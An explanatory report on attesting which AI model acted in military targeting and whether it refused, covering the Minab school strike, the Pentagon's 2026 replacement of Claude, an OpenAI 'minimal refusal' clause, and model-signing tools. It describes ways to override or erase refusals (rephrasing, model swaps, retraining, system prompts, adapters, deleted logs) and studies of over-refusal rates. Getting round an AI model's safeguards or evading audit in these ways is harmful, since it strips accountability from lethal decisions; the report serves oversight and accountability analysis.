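# Proving which AI model acted and that it refused: attestation, tamper-evident logs and key custody in military AI

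## Why it is hard to prove that a machine refused

Armed forces use AI models to sort intelligence, rank targets and draft plans, and these models sometimes refuse, meaning that they decide not to carry out a request or order. Signed files, processors that report which software they loaded, and logs that reveal tampering can help establish which model was running on a computer and what it produced. Engineers developed most of these tools to protect websites, software updates and rented computers. Whether they can also preserve evidence of a refusal against the wishes of the organisation that received it is a newer question, and it concerns law and command as much as cryptography.

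In a hypothetical case, a military planner asks an AI planning model to put a building on the next day's strike list. The model declines because recent images show a painted yard and a separate street entrance, and the file listing the building as a barracks is nine years old. The planner reads the refusal at 2:10, and at 3:10 the building is on the list. A year after the strike, an investigator wants to know whether any person or machine objected.

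The building has a real counterpart in an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. On 28 February 2026 two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Officials who spoke anonymously for the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) said that the site had been entered into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software for the Pentagon, under its old label as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but had recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the warning had no effect on the target list. The case involved a human analyst and missed intelligence rather than a machine's refusal, but a recorded refusal could go unheeded for the same reason.

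### How an override happens, and what it leaves behind

An override is a human decision to go ahead despite a refusal. The planner's quickest route is to bypass the model, either by typing the building into the list by hand or by asking a colleague whose software has no model in it. The list then holds an entry with a user name and a time. The model's server may hold a record of the refusal, if whoever set it up turned on logging of requests and replies. Nothing links the two records, so an investigator who sees only the list sees a routine nomination. The legal scholars Grimal and Pollard describe a human version of this in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*. When a nuclear launch order reaches several people at once, one part of the launch team may disobey while another carries it out without hesitation.

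The planner can also rephrase the request after a refusal, though this takes a little longer. The new request might leave out the recent images, or call the building a barracks without saying how old the file is. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so asking an identical question several times may also produce a different answer. If the planning software keeps only the last version of a plan, the surviving record can be worse than no record, because it leaves out the refusal and shows the model recommending the building, which the planner can then cite.

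Retraining changes the model itself, so that it complies with a whole class of requests from then on. An hour is a short time for that, but the operator, the military organisation that runs the model, may have months before the next campaign. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues at the defence company EdgeRunner AI argue for military models that refuse nothing, and they modified one so that it answered far more of the queries it had previously refused. Retraining leaves a new file of weights, the numbers that make up a model, on the disk, and this file contains no list of what the old version refused.

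An operator can override a refusal by replacing the model with a retrained version, an earlier version or a rival company's product. In the planning software, the replacement may require changing only one line in a settings file, and by default the only trace is that line and perhaps the date of the edit. An investigator can learn little from the edit alone, because innocent reasons for such edits are common, and the Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic's Claude in 2026 grew out of a contract dispute. *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that the US government must keep the power to freeze an approved version of any mission-critical model and to return to an earlier one. That power is useful when an update goes wrong or a supplier withdraws, but it can also be used to remove a model that refuses.

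It is uncertain how often planners would meet a refusal. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of military questions for language models, refusals were rare, and the model Qwen 3 Next 80B declined nine questions, or 1.7 per cent. FitzGerald and colleagues found refusal rates as high as 98.2 per cent, on 221 queries that US Army veterans had written because models were likely to refuse them. Neither figure measures how often models refuse staff at work, and they differ largely because the teams chose their questions differently. The few refusals in *ARMOR 2025* tended to concentrate in questions of high consequence, such as whom a unit may engage and how it may handle detainees. The invented order raises questions of this kind.

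### The officer's refusal and the machine's

An officer who refuses an order leaves evidence. Somebody gave the order, often within earshot of others, and the refusal leads to reports and perhaps to a charge and a hearing. The officer also risks punishment, which under British law can be up to ten years in prison for disobeying a lawful command. First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006 because he believed the war was unlawful. He failed to persuade a court and left the US Army with the worst administrative discharge an officer can receive. Grimal and Pollard compare his case with that of a German major who refused to work on a NATO computing project that might have supported the same war. A German court acquitted the major in 2005 and upheld a right to other duties. Although the outcomes were opposite, each case produced a dated court record of the officer's reasons,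 so neither army could have replaced the officer and claimed that nobody had objected.

A model that refuses an order does not risk punishment as an officer does. Grimal and Pollard count this in its favour, since a machine could refuse a nuclear launch "without fear for its job", its standing or its family. But the lack of risk also makes the refusal weaker evidence. People seldom invite a court martial for no reason, so an officer's willingness to face one suggests that the objection was serious. A dismissed officer can also still testify ten years later, whereas if the operator deletes a model, the only evidence left is what other people chose to store. Grimal and Pollard's "very simple answer" to a machine that disobeys wrongly is to reprogram it, but an operator can also reprogram one that disobeys rightly.

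They nonetheless want machines to be able to refuse. They argue that fear, revenge and the habit of obedience lead soldiers to carry out bad orders, and that a system that checked every order against the laws of war and the rules of engagement would prevent some of this. The mildest response in their design tells the order-giver about the problem and lets a similar order through. A stronger one rejects the order but accepts similar ones, and the strongest blocks similar orders too. For nuclear launch they recommend the mildest, which cautions the human but leaves the decision to them. The human may then rephrase the order, so a record of the first reply may be the only evidence that the machine gave a warning.

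Defenders of command argue that because the commander answers for the strike, the commander must be able to overrule the machine. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani read the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as requiring that ability. Holland Michel adds in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* that being prevented by a machine from breaking the law does not count as following it, because the machine has taken away the person's choice.

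People who disagree about whether a machine's refusal should be binding can still agree that it should be recorded. US targeting doctrine from April 2026 anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, while a Pentagon official insists that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". If they do, overriding a refusal is one of those decisions, and recording it takes no authority from them. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) defends undivided command responsibility and welcomes an audit trail as evidence for holding a commander to account. He also warns against confusing traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, with accountability, which requires a human to answer for the result. A court or an inquiry would have to supply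 the accountability, so the technical problem is producing the trace, which is harder than it sounds.

### Four claims that need different evidence

"The machine refused" can mean any of four claims: that this model was installed, that this model produced this output, that this model refused, or that nobody got the refused task done another way.

Installation is the easiest to show because it is a matter of files on a disk. Some offices already keep inventories of their models for other purposes. Pentagon guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires teams to record the models and versions they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule would not apply to a planner compiling a strike list. Even a perfect inventory would not show an investigator which model ran, because a server can hold two models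 and run either of them.

Tying an output to a model requires evidence of what the model did in a particular case, and its presence in a system does not provide that. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven used Claude to rank targets by importance and to draft legal justifications for strikes. Knowing this did not establish whether AI had identified the school in Minab as a target, or whether a human had verified it, so more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives had to ask the Pentagon.

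A refusal is also only a piece of text. Anyone could have written it, including an officer looking for someone to blame or the company that makes or supplies the model, once a strike has gone wrong. Asking the model again does not settle whether it refused, because the original reply depended on instructions and documents that the software supplied along with the planner's words, and partly on chance. A second refusal would show only what the model tends to do, and a compliant answer would not prove that the first refusal never happened.

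Deciding whether the text amounts to a refusal takes some judgement. FitzGerald and colleagues had to separate replies in which a model declined for reasons of safety or policy from vague replies that evaded the question and replies in which the model lacked the information. They put blank replies in a fourth group, because these presumably came from a filter that the supplier had placed around the model. The invented reply is a borderline case. The planner could claim that the model had only flagged an old file, and that a colleague then checked the building and found that it was a barracks. To test that claim, the investigator needs the exact request, the accompanying documents and the reply, bound together so that nobody can replace one of them afterwards.

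Proving that nobody got the same thing done another way requires evidence about other models, other terminals and telephone calls. A flawless record of one model's replies contains no such evidence. Its entries may be unaltered, but the record is not complete, meaning that it does not include everything that happened. A designer could partly address this by making the strike list reject any building that does not have the model's reply attached. That would expose a planner who types in an entry by hand, but it would do nothing about a commander who reads coordinates to a crew over the phone.

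### Hashes, signatures, enclaves and logs

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Any change to the file, even to one weight among billions, produces a very different hash. Suppose the army tested its planning model in March and recorded the hash. If the file on the server has the same hash in June, it is for all practical purposes the same file.

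The investigator also needs to know who vouched for the March file, which a digital signature can show. The signer creates the signature with a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Suppose the vendor signs the hash of the March file. A technician who swaps in another model can compute the new file's hash in minutes but cannot produce the vendor's signature on it. This protection fails if someone else gets a copy of the private key, because they can then sign anything with it. Someone with a copy of the key that signs replies could sign a refusal that never took place.

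An enclave is a part of a processor designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or changing the code and memory inside it. If the planning model runs in an enclave, together with the key that signs its replies, the army's system administrator can still switch the server off but should not be able to change "declined" to "recommended" and obtain a valid signature on the result. The hardware can also send a distant party a signed report of the software it has loaded, which is called remote attestation. Of the tools here, this comes closest to tying an output to a model, but it depends heavily on the enclave actually keeping the operator out.

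An append-only log lets an outsider detect whether someone has changed or deleted an old entry. In a simple version, each entry includes a hash of the one before. If the refusal is entry 41 and somebody rewrites it, the hash in entry 42 no longer matches. But a keeper with the only copy can also rewrite entry 42 and every later entry so that all the hashes match. An outsider can then detect the change only if someone other than the keeper recorded a hash of the log before the rewriting.

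### The owner of the record

The party with a motive to erase the refusal usually owns the machine, the network and the log, so it doesn't have to break in like the outside intruder that designers of secure systems often have in mind. An administrator can turn logging off before the planner asks, restore the server from the previous night's backup, or let a thirty-day deletion rule erase the entry. The planner can put the awkward questions to a spare machine that keeps no log. The owner can also classify any entry that survives.

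An army can have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since target files would be very useful to an enemy and a record of why a model declined to target a building may reveal what the army's sensors can see. But outsiders have much the same difficulty checking what happened, whatever the reason for the secrecy. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 that the Pentagon's investigation of the Minab strike had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had still not released a report. The newspaper's account of the inquiry came from participants who were willing to talk, and there may be no such witness to a planning model's refusal.

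If the vendor held the log instead, it would have much more reason to keep proof that its model refused before a disaster than proof that it complied. A Palantir spokesperson said that there was no evidence its software was at fault at Minab. That may well be right, but the Pentagon and its contractors hold most of the evidence that would test the claim. For the investigator in the invented case, a signed refusal in a log that only the army holds is about as reliable as the army's word. It would be stronger evidence if somebody outside the army had a copy, or at least a dated hash of it, but the army would have had to agree to that before the planner asked about the building.

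## The Pentagon's replacement of Claude in 2026

Between March and October 2026, the US military removed Claude, Anthropic's language model, from its systems and turned to models from rival companies. Anthropic sued, and the lawsuits made emails, draft contract terms and sworn technical statements public. These records show in unusual detail what replacing a military model involves. Anthropic had turned the Pentagon down in a dispute over two limits in the company's terms of use. Claude itself had not refused an order.

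### The contract dispute

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a version for national security users, Claude Gov. Its usage policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. Officials told Anthropic that it must drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

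On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, extended the demand to all the department's contracts for AI services, instructing officials in a strategy memorandum to write "any lawful use" into each one.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not set limits on a military beyond those in the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said that federal law and Pentagon policy already ruled out both uses. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," he told CBS News, as quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". To support this accusation, Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a meeting in December 2025 to call the company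 in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. A commander could reasonably object to calling a supplier in the middle of an operation. But the district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage limits.

Anthropic said it limited autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet conduct it reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It said it limited surveillance because AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The second reason was also an answer to Michael, since a promise to obey the law offers little protection where the law has a gap. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, accepted that the military makes military decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him as saying that the exceptions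 "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

If Michael was right about existing law and policy, the two limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic having written them. OpenAI's chief executive said in February that he shared Anthropic's limits, yet OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lawful use without restriction, although OpenAI's contract included some safeguards of its own.

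At a meeting on 24 February Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Otherwise he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The court later held the inconsistency of these threats against the government, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The war with Iran began the next day.

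### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March under two laws. One, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic challenged the first designation in California and the second in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., and the two courts reached opposite results.

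In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, had not given the company a chance to respond first, and had applied the statute too broadly, because Anthropic was not an adversary intent on sabotage. She noted that on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". She also noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose another vendor, so replacing Claude was lawful throughout.

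In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. The government did not rebut the evidence Anthropic gave in reply. Once a Claude model is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot access the model, change it or shut it down, and cannot read what users type into it. The model does not change by itself, and an update means training a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. So if Claude Gov had refused to put a building on a strike list, Anthropic would not have known, and the Pentagon and its contractors would have held any record of the refusal.

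The order does describe Claude refusing some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the civilian public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model in 2025. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's purposes, and the district court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or disliked the solution. Everyone involved treated the refusals as a fault to repair. That was probably right for a disease agency whose work was being blocked by a consumer-grade filter, and it is a fair example of how institutions ordinarily handle refusals they consider mistaken.

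The Washington court was more favourable to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April three judges declined to suspend the second designation during the case. In their order, reprinted in Reason's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they attributed the designation to the company's rejection of the Pentagon's terms. They weighed one company's financial loss against the risk of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

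On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation by two to one, for reasons set out in National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude within the meaning of the 2018 law by training it not to perform certain tasks. The question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also found that the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements, had caused the exclusion, and it accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a review of each system in turn. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She interpreted "otherwise manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any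 contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing a lawful but unwelcome term.

The majority's reasoning is the part of the litigation closest to the subject of machine refusals. Lin had described the usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Katsas looked at the training, which is what makes a model decline requests, and saw a reason to fear that Claude would one day fail to do work the Pentagon considered authorised. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a contract and a trained disposition are different things. Under the second ruling, a company can lose its place as a supplier for building a model that might refuse, even if the model has not yet refused any military order.

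On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had extended a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" to every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. On 18 November, the government urged the court to reject the request (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's ruling against the wider restrictions stands.

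### What the change of supplier cost

The Pentagon's chief information officer gave units 180 days from 5 March, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. Although replacing a model may take only a single edited line in the software, contractors doubted that 180 days was enough. One told Reuters, in a report carried by Military Times, that recertifying the affected systems for military use could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certification takes 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one.

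Much of the work involved what people had built around the model. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, which contained prompts and automated workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Developers also stood to lose the agents they had set up to sift large amounts of data. An official said staff were in some cases using Microsoft Excel to do by hand what Claude had done for them, and that people complied because "no one wants to end their career over this". Others were "slow-rolling" the change in the hope of a settlement.

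The replacement took about seven months. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that a spokesperson confirmed in early October that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". That was roughly a month late but much faster than Saunders had predicted, perhaps partly because the Pentagon had approved xAI for classified work in the same week that it broke with Anthropic.

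Michael and the contractors who spoke to Reuters gave different accounts of how Claude compares with its replacements. Michael told reporters on 10 September that the transition had "been great". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports him saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Months earlier, the contractors had preferred Claude, and one complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. The companies had released newer models in between, so both accounts could be right. Michael was also defending his own department's decision, and the contractors had put a lot of work into Claude. Nobody has published a side-by-side trial on military tasks that would settle the question.

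Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, which at the time did not let users build agents or connect it to their email, and putting Claude back would not have fixed either problem.

Anthropic bore a large part of the cost. Judson, Wingrove and Eastland reported in *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products* that it lost an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of restrictions could remove 50 to 100 per cent of its defence-related revenue and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The Washington judges were less persuaded, noting that the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A smaller supplier might not survive the same treatment, and any supplier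 can now consider these figures when deciding how readily its next military model should refuse.

A commander who ignores one refusal bears none of this expense. The planner in the invented case can type in the entry in a minute or two and leave the model where it is, without recertifying anything or rebuilding a workflow. A single override is therefore "near-costless" even though changing a military's AI supplier is not, and the expense of changing suppliers does not protect against overrides.

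The migration may even have made it easier to override a single refusal. Michael's main lesson was that the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on one model and should have several. That is sensible purchasing and protects the military if a supplier fails or falls behind, but it also means that when one model refuses a request, the user may be able to try another in the same software. The next change of supplier should also be easier, because rival models will already have their approvals.

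### Which model Maven was running

On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved off Claude and that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago". TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"* summarises a BBC report from early October that differed from his account. Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, and that the model had supported operations against Iran. They described it as part of Maven, where it helped identify potential targets. One said staff had used Anthropic's tools throughout the dispute, including Mythos, a newer model with strong cybersecurity skills.

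The two accounts can be partly reconciled. Michael had left a tenth of the work unfinished, and the uses that the BBC's sources dated to the previous week could belong to that tenth. TVN24 gives no date for when Claude stopped working inside Maven. But Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst and former Pentagon official, told the BBC that Claude had been hard to remove quickly because it was deeply integrated with Maven. Her statement fits poorly with a Maven migration that had ended months earlier.

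"Maven" may also refer to more than one thing. If a query went to ChatGPT through a workflow that a developer had written with Claude Code, Michael could fairly count that workflow as moved, while an analyst who remembered building it might not. Some of Maven's users might also have switched while others waited. Anthropic could not settle the matter because it cannot see what runs on the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon and Palantir presumably could, but the public has had to choose between the word of a senior official and that of anonymous sources.

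### The strike on the school in Minab

The same question matters far more for 28 February, the day of the Minab strike. The order to stop using Claude had been issued the day before and allowed six months to comply, so the military still had access to the model. Press reports said it was part of Maven at the time. It is not publicly known whether anyone used it on this target.

The Pentagon's inquiry opened in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting, says investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike while a separate intelligence review fell behind. President Trump had at first blamed Iran. NPR later confirmed that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, its presenter said in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

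The fullest account of the findings comes from Bloomberg, whose sources said that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI had all contributed to the school strike. The Straits Times carried Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, which adds that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the findings would stay unpublished at least until after the elections of 3 November. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. The defence policy bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that the findings were still unreleased on 26 November.

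The published death tolls differ, mostly by small amounts. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) itemises the final figure of 156 that Minab's prosecutor announced in early April: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a teacher. Drop Site News, an investigative outlet that interviewed survivors and rescuers, also reports at least 156 dead, including 120 children. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The prosecutor counted pupils and Bloomberg counted children, so a few victims who were not enrolled at the school might explain the difference, but that is a guess. Iranian state broadcaster PressTV was still using a higher total of 168 in July, in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre*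 (2026). The figure of 156 has the best support because it comes with a breakdown that sums to the total.

Palantir says there is no evidence against its software. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one, The Next Web reported. His answer is consistent with the evidence in the California case, where nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, so he had no better way of finding out than the public did.

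Bloomberg's phrase "over-reliance on AI" does not identify a model either. Maven combines several kinds of software, and the staff could have relied too heavily on a language model's ranking, an older program that recognises objects in images, or an impression that a machine had already checked the list.

### What a record of model versions could settle

If the servers behind Maven had kept signed, dated records of which model answered each query, and someone outside the Pentagon held a copy, an investigator could settle the disagreement between Michael and the BBC's sources by finding the last entry that named Claude. The records would have to cover every server, because Claude could have kept running unnoticed on one that kept none. They would also show whether Claude was answering queries in Maven on 28 February, but the investigator would also need the queries and replies to tell whether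 any of them concerned the school.

A record of this kind could also have answered part of the government's case against Anthropic. If the Pentagon had kept the hash of each model it tested, it could easily have checked whether a model had been altered in the middle of a war. By the summer, however, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model's behaviour "in advance", before delivering it. A hash would not reveal that change, because the altered model would be the one the Pentagon tested and approved. Only the testing could catch it, and tests can easily miss rare behaviour.

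Evidence about software versions is irrelevant to the original dispute, which was over whether a supplier may write limits into a military contract.

For Minab, such a record would probably help least with the causes that investigators reportedly found. A correctly signed model could have processed the school's outdated entry without fault and passed every check. A record that also preserved the inputs, with the date of each image and file, would at least show how old the information was and who had it on screen.

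Over-reliance is harder to document because the evidence is what people did not do. Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*, an Iranian account that relays Bloomberg's findings, reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody on it had examined the Minab site before the strike. If that is accurate, nobody carried out the most important check, and no model's log would have recorded the omission.

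## Signed model files and the Pentagon's request for fewer refusals

In early 2026, while the Pentagon was arguing with Anthropic about contract terms, it also asked OpenAI for models that refuse less often. The request became public because The Intercept, an American news outlet, sued for the military's AI contracts under the Freedom of Information Act. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes the more than 400 pages it received. One document, amendment P00003 to a deal worth up to $200 million, requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), the document defines these as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

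OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the clause took effect. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the department had proposed the wording in an earlier draft, but the company rejected it and the executed contract does not include it. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. However, The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

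The Justice Department lawyer for the Pentagon in the lawsuit confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days after that said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, without giving a definite date. A later amendment, dated 27 February, has the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. Nobody outside the two organisations can check the denials. They may well be true, since agencies do release the wrong file by mistake, but even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon wanted the clause.

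The Pentagon had an ordinary reason to want fewer refusals, since a targeting staff could do little with a model that always declined to help prioritise drone strikes. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to do this. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, suspects that "minimal refusal" means few safeguards or none. OpenAI says that its tools still refuse uses that cross its published limits, such as mass domestic surveillance. The clause is too vague to show which reading is right, because it gives no refusal rate, no set of requests on which to measure one, and no earlier model for comparison.

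Suppose the planning model in the invented case declined to list the school in September, but the version in service in October agrees to list it. Signed files can provide evidence that the model changed, but an investigator needs tests to show that the change reduced refusals.

### How model signing works

Software companies have long signed their programs so that a computer can reject an altered copy. Google, the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer adapted the practice to AI models through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. When Google announced the first stable version of their signing library, it explained that nobody can inspect a model's weights by reading them, so an attacker could change the model's behaviour by altering them slightly.

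A large model is a folder of files. The weights usually fill several of them, and smaller files hold the configuration and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model processes. The library computes a hash of every file and lists each file's name with its hash in a manifest. In the format published by OpenSSF, a single signature covers the whole manifest, so changing, adding or removing an entry invalidates the signature. To make the signature, the library hashes the manifest and signs the result with a private key. A common algorithm for signing is ECDSA, according to *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine-learning files.

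Keeping a private key safe for years is hard, and Sigstore, a free signing service, makes it unnecessary. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a work email address. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that account for a few minutes, and the signer uses the key once and throws it away. Sigstore also enters the signature in a public log, where the account's owner can look for signatures that somebody else made in their name. An army would probably not want entries about a classified model in a public log, but the library also accepts an ordinary long-lived key, which the army or the vendor would have to guard.

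The signature goes into a small separate file that accompanies the model. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, this file also holds the public key or certificate and, for a Sigstore signature, the log entry's identifier and time, and proof that the entry is in the log.

When a server loads the model, it should recompute every hash, compare the results with the manifest and check the signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how to do this with one typed command, which must name the expected signer. In IBM's *Signature verification*, the command for checking Granite models gives a particular IBM email address as the signer and skips two items that version-control software leaves in the folder. Skipping those items is harmless, but an administrator could use the same option to skip a file that matters.

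Google recommends checking a model's signature before every use, including before further training. Many servers do not do this automatically. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but checking them on the servers that download them "remains manual", according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). A Sigstore add-on can run the check before a program starts, but only if somebody has labelled the program for it. The check covers only the files on the disk. Proving that the signed model is the one answering questions requires special hardware.

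### When one file changes

Suppose the planning model consists of four files, and the vendor signed their manifest on 1 September. In October someone retrains the model, which changes only one of the two weight files. The hashes below are invented and show only the first four characters.

| File | September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, part 1 | 8c41 | 8c41 |
| Weights, part 2 | e07b | 5d92 |
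| Configuration | 19fa | 19fa |
| Tokenizer | b36e | b36e |

The manifest now differs in one line, so the September signature is no longer valid for it. If army technicians retrained the model without the vendor, they cannot produce the vendor's signature, and a server that requires one will not load the new file. They could sign the manifest with an army key and configure the server to accept it, but the change of signer would itself be evidence. If the vendor retrained the model, it signs the new manifest and every check passes.

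The contract document describes a case of that last kind. Model signing mainly protects against an outsider who tampers with a file on its way to the customer. If a vendor builds a model that refuses less because the customer asked for one, the vendor will sign it and the signature will be valid. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) says people should first decide whether they trust the signer, because a valid signature shows who made a claim but doesn't show that the claim is true.

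Anyone who kept both signed manifests can prove that the weights changed between September and October and that the vendor approved the new ones. But the hashes would differ just as much if the vendor had only corrected how the model reads map references. The more worrying explanation, that the vendor made the model refuse less, is technically realistic because a defence contractor has already made a military model refuse far less often with little loss of performance on other military tasks.

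### What a hash of the weights misses

An operator can also change how often a model refuses without changing its weights. The easiest way is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that software places ahead of the user's request. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) tested the effect of a system prompt in *From Rogue to Safe AI*. They sent eight models requests that would break the laws of war, first without a system prompt and then with one that set out what those laws prohibit. With the same weights, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused with an explanation in 24.53 per cent of cases without the prompt and 98.45 per cent with it. This prompt encouraged fuller refusals, but an operator could write one that discouraged them.

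An adapter is a small file of extra weights that software loads on top of a model's main weights. Developers use adapters because retraining a whole model is expensive. Adding an adapter leaves the main weight files and their hashes unchanged, so a manifest that lists only those files would not show that an adapter had changed the model's behaviour.

Decoding settings control how random the choice of each word is. With more randomness, a model that nearly always declines a request will comply a little more often.

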